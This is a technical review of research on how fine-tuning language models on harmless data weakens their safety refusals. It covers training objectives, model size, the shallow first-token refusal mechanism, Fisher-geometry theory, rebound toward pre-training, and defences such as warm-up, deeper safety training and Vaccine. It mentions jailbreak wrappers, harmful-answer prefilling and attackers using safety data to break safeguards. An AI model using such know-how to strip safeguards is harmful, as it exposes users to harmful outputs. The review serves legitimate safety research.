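The main model, Llama-3.1-8B, was trained with LoRA on school maths, engineering questions, legal reasoning or cybersecurity. The training data ranged from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens, or roughly 200 to 6,300 examples of Alpaca's average length. The safety test used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, wrapped in five well-known prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing. The reported rates therefore describe resistance to simple attacks, and might be different for an ordinary user's plain requests.

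Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the six objectives gave similar rates at 25,000 and 50,000 tokens and began to diverge at about 200,000. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO became vulnerable fastest. On maths at 800,000 tokens, the model trained with ORPO had a rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems, while the one trained with inoculation prompting had a rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. They saw similar patterns in four other models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They conclude that the objective has little effect on safety in short runs but becomes a main influence in long ones.

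The clearest graph of this divergence covers just one attack prompt, one model and one dataset. Their averages over all five prompts and all budgets give much weaker support:

| Objective | Maths | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
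| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

Outside maths, the best and worst objectives differ by at most 1.6 points, and all the 95% intervals overlap. On maths, ORPO has the lowest average, but its interval overlaps with supervised fine-tuning's. KL regularisation is clearly worse than supervised fine-tuning, at 11.5% against 8.5%, although the paper describes it as consistently slowing the growth of vulnerability.

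Averaging over budgets would shrink a difference that appears only in long runs, so the overlap does not rule out a late divergence. But if two objectives start level and one then deteriorates more slowly, that one must have the lower average. On maths, KL regularisation has the higher average, which is the opposite of what slower deterioration would produce.

The paper also prints the KL objective with the wrong sign:

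$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \mathcal{L}_{task} - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. Training minimizes the whole expression, so the minus sign would reward the model for moving away from its starting point. A penalty needs a plus sign, so the minus may be only a misprint. The penalty's weight λ was also only 0.001, so the experiment shows little about what a stronger penalty would do.

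The methods compared also differed in their training data, not only in their objectives. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected examples for DPO and ORPO, which gave those two methods information about safety that supervised fine-tuning lacked. This may partly explain ORPO's good result on maths, but it can't be the whole explanation, because DPO had the same information and did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

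The six objectives gave about the same rate at 50,000 tokens, but this doesn't mean short runs are safe. Fifty thousand tokens is about 400 examples of Alpaca's length, and by 400 examples the damaged runs in Cao and colleagues' study had risen by a median of 18 points. Vennemeyer and colleagues, however, used a learning rate one tenth of that in Cao and colleagues' study, and none of their datasets consisted of general instructions.

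Longer training changed the attitudes some models expressed, which refusal tests would not detect. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave the models questions designed to detect Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic attitudes. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of maths, models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed with such attitudes more often than the starting model did. ORPO and KL regularisation produced no significant change. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed roughly level under most of the training objectives.

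### Larger models

Cao and colleagues gave three sizes of Qwen3 the same training on 1,600 Alpaca examples. Averaged over three seeds, the harmful-response rate rose by 22.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 19.2 in the 14-billion model and 14.9 in the 32-billion model. On Dolly, however, the 32-billion model lost slightly more safety than the 14-billion one. The comparison also can't separate the effect of size from that of earlier training, because Alibaba trained the two smaller models to imitate larger Qwen3 models and gave the largest one reinforcement learning.

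*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar test. After one epoch on Dolly with LoRA, the average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.300 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.204 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.224 for Qwen2.5-32B. The two Qwen scores are within each other's margins of error. Larger models may lose somewhat less safety, but moving from 14 to 32 billion parameters may not help.

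None of these experiments used an open-weight model above 32 billion parameters, though customisers can now train models many times larger. There is also little evidence about models that reason before they answer. Cao and colleagues tried one, a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, but it almost stopped reasoning after fine-tuning on instruction data. They left it out of their main results because the judge was comparing direct answers with answers that had followed a chain of reasoning.

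### The shapes of the curves

| Study | What grew | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Epochs on Alpaca | No steady rise with further epochs |
| Fraser and colleagues | Epochs on instruction data | Rises or stays level |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Epochs, mostly on task data | Rises, then generally falls |
| Guo and colleagues, all weights | Examples and steps, 100 to 5,000 examples | Jumps by 100, then roughly level |
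| Guo and colleagues, LoRA | Examples and steps, 100 to 5,000 examples | Gradual rise |
| Cao and colleagues, damaged runs | Examples and steps, 200 to 1,600 examples | Rises, then levels off |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues, supervised | Tokens, 25,000 to 800,000 | Level at first, then rises under one attack prompt |

Some of these curves may be different parts of the same curve. A fast rise followed by a plateau would look flat if the first measurement came after the rise, and steep if the last came before the plateau. Results for Llama-3.1-8B give some support for this. Guo and colleagues' LoRA run on 5,000 Alpaca examples took nearly 800 steps and ended at 45%. Cao and colleagues' runs on the same dataset took 200 steps and ended between 34% and 59%. The tests and settings differed, but the longer run doesn't appear to have done much more damage.

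The later fall in harm does not fit this pattern. A useful experiment, which none of these studies included, would compare 1,000 examples repeated four times with 4,000 examples used once, at the same number of steps and with several seeds.

### Is there a scaling law?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts a result from quantities such as the size of the model or the length of training. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fitted one to forgetting. He trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on new instructions or on recent news articles, with LoRA adapters of six different sizes. His measure of forgetting, F, is the mismatch between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the starting model's on Wikipedia text. With P for the number of trained parameters and N for the number of steps, the formula has the form

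$$F(P,N) = s - c\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. As N grows, b/N shrinks, so less is subtracted from s and forgetting rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. The formula accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting on the instruction data and 98% on the news data. Kalajdzievski also found that forgetting rose almost linearly as the fine-tuning loss fell. If a customiser used a smaller adapter or stopped early, the model would forget less mainly because it had learned less.

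The fit is good, but it describes drift on encyclopaedia articles, in one model, between 50 and 260 steps. Kalajdzievski checked safety separately by reading the answers to 50 harmful requests. The starting model refused 32 of them, the model trained on news refused 24, and the model trained on instructions refused 16. The news model kept more of its refusals than the instruction model but lost much more accuracy on a test of science questions, so a general measure of forgetting is a poor substitute for a safety test.

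*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) gives power laws that relate forgetting in 12 subject areas to the amount of data and the size of the model. It also measures forgetting against the behaviour learned in pre-training, so its laws do not predict harmful answers. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) predicts from theory that early safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time. It also points out that if harmless training damaged safety only by random overlap, safety should decline smoothly and gradually, whereas several experiments have found sharp early drops.

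No one has established a scaling law for how often fine-tuned models give harmful answers. The number of examples alone can't predict the rate, since Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time in one case and 59% in another, both after 1,600 examples. A formula would also have to account for the kind of data, the learning rate and the training method, and even then two runs with different random seeds could end 26 percentage points apart.

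Customisers can measure how their own model's safety changes by saving copies during training and testing each one. An early check is not enough, because in 15 of the 22 damaged runs that Cao and colleagues followed, less than half of the final rise had appeared after 200 examples. A company that trains on 1,000 customer chats this year and 5,000 the next should run the full safety test again on the second model, even if the first one passed.

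## Why harmless data can undo safety training

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why harmless data weakens refusals, and more than one could be true of the same model. Each makes a prediction that an experiment can check:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Forgetting | Other skills missing from the data decline along with refusals |
| Shallow safety training | The damage starts in the first few words of an answer |
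| Poor optimisation settings | Gentler training on the same data teaches the task with less damage |
| Few weights | Safety depends on a small part of the model that a customiser could protect |
| Curved training path | Training drifts into that part even if it starts by avoiding it |
| Pull towards pre-training | Almost any further training reverses recent safety training |

The strongest experimental evidence concerns the first words of an answer and the first steps of training.

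### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the simplest explanation. It fits Guo and colleagues' finding that training all of Llama's weights damaged the model's general knowledge as well as its refusals.

It doesn't fit their LoRA results or Kalajdzievski's experiment, in which the model that lost more science accuracy kept more of its refusals. Forgetting alone doesn't explain why refusals can weaken so much while other skills barely change.

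### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training takes a shortcut by mainly changing the first few tokens of an answer. Once a model has written "I cannot", its ordinary language patterns are enough to complete the refusal. On the 330 HEx-PHI requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

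One test used the pretrained version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training. On its own, the model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answers were made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening cut the rate for the pretrained Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned from ordinary text what usually follows such an apology, so safety training could work largely by teaching them to start with one.

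The researchers also used KL divergence to compare the safety-trained and pretrained versions token by token on harmful answers. They differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. Ordinary safety training does little to correct this imbalance. People who write example answers don't begin with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal, and preference training can hardly penalise a model for continuations it almost never writes.

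Harmless data can disturb the first tokens because instruction tuning also teaches models stock openings for harmless requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Many task datasets omit these openings. The phone repair shop's target answer starts with "Form", and the starting model might give that token a probability of only 0.001. The token would then add 6.9 to the loss, ten times as much as a later token with a probability of 0.5. The first training steps therefore greatly change how the model begins its answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that these changes also affect the openings of refusals.

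Most of the damage occurs in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which supports this explanation. Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful-response rate of 1.5% before fine-tuning. When it was fine-tuned on SamSum, a set of dialogues to summarise, the rate rose to 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600. On a dataset of database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

Fraser and colleagues' experiment with answers that the model had written itself also fits this explanation, because those answers kept the model's usual openings and caused far less damage. But they also kept its usual content and style, so the openings may not be the whole reason. The result for school maths is harder to explain, because the worked solutions in GSM8K also begin without a greeting, but training on them raised the Llama-2 model's rate only to 3.3%.

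If shallow safety training is the weakness, deeper safety training should last longer. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on 256 harmful requests. In about half of the training examples, a harmful answer switched to a refusal within 100 tokens. They mixed in the model's own answers to Alpaca instructions to keep it useful. After fine-tuning on SamSum, this version answered 2.1% of requests harmfully, compared with 23.4% for the original. After fine-tuning on the database queries, the rates were 3.8% and 15.4%. The modified model also had more safety training overall, so depth may not explain all of the improvement.

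### Gentler training

The same study has some of the best evidence that much of the damage is avoidable. Qi and colleagues tried two precautions, separately and together. One modified the training loss to limit changes to the first five tokens of an answer. The other was learning-rate warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was 1.5% before fine-tuning.

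| Training data | Neither | Warm-up only | First-token limit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| School maths | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

On SamSum, warm-up prevented nearly all the damage, and the first-token limit did almost nothing without it. For harmless data, warm-up alone did about as well as both together. It did not reduce task performance, with a summarising score of 51.9 against 51.7 for standard training. The study's conclusions focus on the first-token limit because warm-up did little against most of the deliberately harmful datasets in the same experiment.

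The drop on SamSum is nearly 20 points, which is too large to be noise between runs because the standard run's results had a standard deviation of only 2.5 points across three repeats.

After systematic tests, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor optimisation choices often cause the safety problems that people attribute to an inherent trade-off. If they are right, some of the damage in the published curves comes from the researchers' training settings, and someone fine-tuning a model with better settings would see less of it.

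In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive theoretical limits for two kinds of fine-tuning that already take safety into account. In their analysis, the trade-off between safety and capability depends on how similar the datasets are, how much their contexts overlap and how the safety loss changes around the starting weights.

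The two positions can both be right. A theoretical limit describes the best result that someone fine-tuning a model could achieve, and an ordinary run with an abrupt start may lose far more safety than the limit makes unavoidable.

A rough start can't fully explain the damage, though. In the LoRA runs where Cao and colleagues found clear damage, more than half of the median rise came after step 25, well past the ten steps that mattered so much for Llama-2.

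Some models may also need fewer precautions. Without warm-up, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT went from 1.8% to at most 2.9% when fine-tuned on the three harmless datasets in the table. Qi and colleagues trained it at a quarter of Llama-2's learning rate, so either the model or the lower learning rate could be responsible.

### Safety in a small part of the model

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. If safety depends on so few weights, someone fine-tuning the model might keep it safe by protecting those weights and training only the rest.

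Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a part of the model that they could separate in this way. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the pretrained weights from the safety-trained ones to find what the developer's later training had changed. They then used singular value decomposition to split this change into directions ordered by importance, and took the most important ones as a candidate "safety subspace".

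Next, they fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers. If the subspace were specific to safety, the harmful training should have changed it more than the maths did. Both changes lay in the subspace about equally, and no more than in a random subspace of the same size.

The candidate directions mattered for both kinds of training. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the maths update that lay in the subspace, the model learned more maths than when they kept an equally large random part. The same procedure made the harmful update more harmful.

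They also trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers and then removed the part of the update in the subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy, which fell faster than when they removed random directions. They concluded that the directions in the subspace matter for learning in general.

This is a problem for protective methods that assume safety is located in one fixed set of directions. It is consistent with the result about 3% of the weights, because damaging a small set of weights can break refusals even if those weights also serve other functions.

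### How a curved path could reach the sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, the source of the fourth-power law in the previous section, also starts from the idea that safety depends on relatively few directions. It identifies them by sensitivity, meaning how much a small step in each direction changes the model's safe answers. This alone does not explain why harmless training would move the model in those directions.

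The argument assumes that the safety-trained model, with weights θ*, already gives the ideal distribution of safe answers. The loss of safety, Δu, is then the KL divergence between its answers and the fine-tuned model's. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the probabilities of the safe answers respond to small changes in the weights:

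$$F=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\right]$$

Here π is the model's probability of giving answer *y* after prompt *x*, and the average is over prompts and the model's own answers to them. In a model with two independent weights, F might be 100 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Changing the first weight by 0.1 would give ½ × 100 × 0.1², or 0.5. The same change to the second would give only 0.00005.

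In a real model, each sensitive direction usually combines many weights. The eigenvectors of F give these directions, and each eigenvalue measures how sensitive its direction is. The directions with the largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace.

A random update would lie almost entirely outside this subspace. If the model has *n* weights and the subspace has *d* dimensions, on average a fraction *d/n* of the update's squared length lies in the subspace. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in 8 million. On this reasoning, harmless fine-tuning should be safe, and a customiser could ensure this by removing any part of the first update that lies in the subspace.

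But training doesn't follow a straight line, because the gradient changes as the weights change. Let *t* be training time, roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and let *g* be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start. Then

$$\theta(t)-\theta^{*}=-t\,g+\frac{t^{2}}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^{3})$$

The first term is the initial direction, which may avoid the sensitive subspace completely. The second is the bend in the path, which depends on ∇g, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If the bend points partly into the sensitive subspace, the drift into that subspace grows as t². The safety loss then grows as t⁴, because it depends on the square of the drift.

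For example, suppose a model has a weight *x* that has no effect on safety and a weight *y* that safety is sensitive to. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy. While *x* is zero, changing *y* doesn't affect the loss, so training only increases *x*. Once *x* is above zero, increasing *y* also lowers the loss, so training increases *y* too. After a short time *t*, *x* is about t and *y* is about t²/2.

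If the safety loss in this example is 4y², it is approximately t⁴. That gives 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and 0.0016 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16.

The general result holds under three conditions, together called the "Alignment Instability Condition". Nearly all the sensitivity must lie in a few directions, the first update must lie almost entirely outside them, and the curvature must bend the path towards them with strength at least γ. The drift into these directions is then at least γt²/2 minus correction terms, and the lower bound on the safety loss is proportional to γ²t⁴. If the first update already overlaps with the sensitive subspace, the loss grows as t² from the start.

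### Testing the fourth-power law

The law applies only to the early part of training, and it describes KL divergence, which may not rise in step with the harmful-response rate. The printed proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term that could be as large as a multiple of t³, which is larger than t⁴ for short training times. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴, so the error could cancel the whole bound. The two-weight example avoids the problem because its safety loss has no cubic term. A complete proof would need to show that the cubic error is negligible in general.

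The predicted fourth-power curve starts almost flat and then climbs steeply, but the published curves don't have this shape. Cao and colleagues' median rise only doubled between 200 and 400 examples, and Qi and colleagues found most of the damage by the tenth step. The steep part could have ended before either team took its first measurement, so these results don't rule out the fourth-power law.

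The paper's own experiments test two other parts of the theory. The first is whether a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. The researchers estimated F from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, after compressing the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the theory requires. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so the method guaranteed some of this concentration.

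The second test asked whether overlap with the sensitive directions predicts harm. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). These are the average scores for the harmless datasets:

| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
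| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 maths problems made Qwen much more harmful but did not change how harmful Llama was. The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harm, but two of the Llama scores contradict this and suggest that damage is not inevitable. Qwen's learning rate was twice Llama's, so the two models' results are not directly comparable.

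For each run, the researchers calculated an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the actual change in the weights. When they trained all the weights, the harmless datasets had much lower scores than harmful data or bad financial and medical advice. However, the score failed to separate ordinary data from a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked out as especially damaging.

With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harm. The researchers suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which would make a Fisher matrix from the starting model a poor guide. This is a serious limitation because many people customise models with LoRA.

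The score has other weaknesses. It quadruples if the update doubles in size without changing direction, so a high score may only mean that training moved the weights a long way. It also requires the fine-tuned weights, so a customiser could calculate it before running safety tests but not before training.

None of these experiments measured safety loss at a series of early steps, so they don't test whether it grows with the fourth power of training time. A stronger test would be to save the model after each of the first few dozen steps, measure the KL divergence on safe answers, and check whether it grows about sixteenfold when training time doubles.

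An apparently later version of the abstract is more cautious. In it, curvature "can" cause drift into sensitive regions, the three conditions are sufficient for degradation, and fragility is no longer described as an intrinsic property of gradient descent. This version appeared in June 2026 in an online listing for *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026). That title is about attacks and doesn't match the abstract, so the listing has probably mixed up two papers.

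### A pull back towards pre-training

Pre-training uses far more data than safety training, so its effects might be harder to undo. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026), the earlier paper proposes that models are elastic and that further training tends to return them to their pretrained behaviour.

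Huang and colleagues tested this with pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They first used Alpaca to teach the models to follow instructions, then trained them to answer harmful requests safely. When they next trained the models on unsafe answers, the models quickly returned to their earlier safety levels, and longer safety training beforehand did not slow the return. In the reverse test, models first trained to misbehave soon stopped when they were trained on harmless answers.

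Training on unsafe answers directly teaches a model not to refuse, so this experiment is a poor guide to benign fine-tuning. In a closer test, Huang and colleagues safety-trained models on sets of refusals that varied in diversity, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca. Safety declined. Among models at the same safety level, it declined faster in those trained on less diverse refusals, such as a single fixed template.

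Their theory offers a reason. Supervised training raises the probability of the target tokens and lowers the probability of whatever the model currently prefers. If the model currently prefers a refusal, this second effect works against safety. In a simplified case where safe and unsafe answers begin with different tokens, the "rebound force" on safety is

$$-s\sum_i a_i^2+(1-s)\sum_j b_j^2$$

where *s* is the probability that the answer will be safe, *a* gives the probabilities of the possible next tokens among safe answers, and *b* gives them among unsafe answers. A negative total pushes the model towards unsafe answers.

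Suppose *s* is 0.9. If every safe answer opens with the same token, the first sum is 1 and the first term is −0.9. If ten openings are equally likely, the sum is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, and the term shrinks to −0.09. Llama-2 opens with one of two phrases in 96% of cases, which is close to the first case, so this theory and the first-words explanation identify the same weakness.

The forces are too complex to measure in a large model, so the experiments check only whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. The safety training was much shorter than a developer would use, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not hold at industrial scale.

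The safety tests excluded Qwen3-8B because its pretrained version already behaved safely. If fine-tuning returns such a model to its pretrained behaviour, it may still refuse harmful requests.

### Displaced or erased

A model that stops refusing may retain much of what it learned in safety training. Huang and colleagues tested this by training models for safety, reversing the effect, and then repeating the safety training. They started the second round from versions whose safety scores had returned to about the original level. Models that had received more safety training in the first round relearned it faster. If the reversal had completely erased the first round, the amount of training in that round should have made no difference.

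Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also argue that safe behaviour shifts rather than disappears. They measured three models' losses on individual texts before and after fine-tuning. For harmful texts, the two sets of losses correlated at 0.85 or higher, both with LoRA and when all the weights were trained. For coding, medical and reading questions, the correlation ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. They also changed the weights slightly in chosen directions and mapped how the loss responded. For one Llama model, the shape of this map before and after fine-tuning differed by 1.5% for harmful texts and 20% for general instructions.

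The high correlation is weaker evidence than faster relearning. It means that texts with a relatively high loss before fine-tuning still had a relatively high loss afterwards. If the loss on every harmful text fell by the same amount, the correlation would be 1, even though the model had become more likely to write all of them.

Cao and colleagues found that harmfulness "remains linearly decodable" after benign fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, meaning that a simple classifier can still use the model's internal activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. This is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions, because two groups of points can spread out along the same directions and still lie on opposite sides of a line. The information that a request is harmful may therefore remain in a model that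 no longer uses it to refuse.

If so, restoring refusals may take much less training than creating them did. But bad behaviour persists in the same way. When Huang and colleagues trained models to misbehave and then corrected them, a few more steps on the bad data brought the misbehaviour back. A safety test of the corrected model would not show how easily this could happen.

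## Choosing a starting model whose safety training lasts

A model's safety score before fine-tuning is a poor guide to its score afterwards. Guo and colleagues gave two copies of Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Neither copy then gave a harmful answer to any HEx-PHI request. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

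| Starting version | Before | All weights, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

The version with 256 extra examples started out safer than the standard model but ended up less safe in all three cases. Even 10,000 examples did not always help. After LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time with the extra safety training and 9.1% without it.

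Researchers have tried to make safety training last longer by changing the data it uses, the training method or the pre-training that comes before it. People who fine-tune a model usually can't see which of these its developer has used, but they can fine-tune a few candidates and compare how well their safety training lasts.

### Similarity between the safety data and the task data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether safety training lasts longer when its examples are unlike the customiser's data. They had to build their own models because developers rarely publish their safety data. They trained the base Llama-2-7B model on 52,000 ordinary conversations and added refusals that Llama-2-7B-Chat had written in response to harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset.

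To measure similarity, they ran every example through a version of Llama-2 that had no safety training. They recorded the model's internal activations at the last token of each answer, which gives a long list of numbers, or vector. They then compared pairs of vectors by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Hsiung and colleagues averaged each safety example's similarity to all the task examples. They ranked the safety examples by this average and kept the top or bottom 1,000 or 5,000. They also drew random sets of the same sizes.

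They then fine-tuned each model for three epochs on Alpaca or SamSum. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to HEx-PHI requests, which the paper calls the harmfulness score.

| Safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After SamSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0 | 44.7 | 39.0 |
| 5,000 random | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
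| All 7,774 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 |

The three sets of 5,000 examples produced models that looked equally safe before fine-tuning and differed only afterwards. Hsiung and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2-13B, two Gemma-2 models and a small Qwen3 model. In all 18 comparisons across the five models on these two harmless datasets, the least similar safety data left the model safer than the most similar data did, by 1 to 20 percentage points, with a median of 5.

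The paper reports a reduction of up to 10.33 points. Llama-2-13B shows a gap of that size on SamSum, where the rate was 80.3% with the most similar data and 70.0% with the least similar. Neither model is safe to release. Many of the gaps are small enough to be sampling error, so their consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single result.

The amount of safety data usually mattered more than its similarity. Using all 7,774 examples beat using only the 5,000 least similar ones in eight of ten comparisons. So a developer would gain little by discarding similar examples and might do better to add dissimilar ones.

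Hsiung and colleagues suggest that similar datasets activate overlapping parts of the model, so fine-tuning concentrates its changes on the weights that produce refusals. Their direct test of this is weak. It used deliberately harmful training data, and after five steps the rates were 73.3% for the most similar set and 70.3% for the least similar. Variety could be another explanation, since the least similar sets had a wider spread of similarity scores, and more diverse refusals lasted longer in the previous section's rebound experiments.

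Hsiung and colleagues propose that a fine-tuning service compare a customer's data with the safety data used to train each available model, then recommend the model whose safety data is least similar. The calculation took them 5 to 10 minutes per task on one GPU. They have not tested this method for choosing between released models, which differ in much more than their safety data.

Most customisers couldn't run the comparison because they don't have the safety data. Hsiung and colleagues advise developers to keep that data private, since an attacker could use it to design training examples that break the safeguards. A developer could run the comparison itself and give the customer only the score.

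### Safety training beyond the first words

If ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, developers can train the model to refuse later in the answer too. Qi and colleagues did this with the examples from the previous section in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal. For a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, a refusal *r*, and the model's own earlier answer *y'* to a harmless prompt *x'*, the training objective is

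$$\min_{\theta}\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\right]$$

The first term trains the model to refuse, and the second keeps it useful. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2, which gave the first term a fifth of the weight.

When given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer 51.5% of the time, and the retrained model did so 2.9% of the time. The retrained model was slightly less useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older model, while the original won 51.8%.

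The retrained model also kept most of its safety after benign fine-tuning, and adding learning-rate warm-up preserved more of it. With both retraining and warm-up, the harmful-response rate was 0.6% after SamSum, 1.5% after the database queries and 0.9% after school maths. The original model's rate was 1.5% before any fine-tuning. Task scores were about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning of the original model.

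The method needed only 256 harmful requests, so a customiser could apply it to an open-weight model before the main fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from one model released in 2023 and three narrow tasks. In Guo and colleagues' work, 256 extra safety examples did not protect Llama-3.1-8B's safety training when the model was fine-tuned on general instructions. A customiser should therefore test the treated model as a separate candidate.

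### Simulating later changes during safety training

Developers can also use safety training to prepare a model for the changes that fine-tuning causes. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found that fine-tuning on harmful examples shifts a model's embeddings, the numbers it uses internally to represent text. Their method, Vaccine, disturbs the embeddings during safety training so that the model learns to keep refusing despite such shifts.

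Each training step has two passes, as *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) explains. The first uses the safety data to find the shift that would most increase the loss on those examples. The second applies this shift and updates the weights to reduce the loss despite it. With ε for the shift and ρ for its maximum size, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta,\varepsilon)$$

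Suppose a model refuses whenever a certain internal value is above 0.5, and a harmful request produces 0.6. If fine-tuning lowers the value by 0.2, the model stops refusing. Vaccine lowers the value by 0.2 during safety training and adjusts the weights until the model refuses despite the reduction.

Vaccine needs a lot of memory because it stores a shift for every layer, so Targeted Vaccine shifts only selected layers. A related method, Booster, works on the weights instead and tries to reduce how much the model learns from harmful examples. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines Vaccine and Booster. None of these methods requires the developer to see customers' data, and *Antibody* (2026) points out that the developer has to do the extra work only once.

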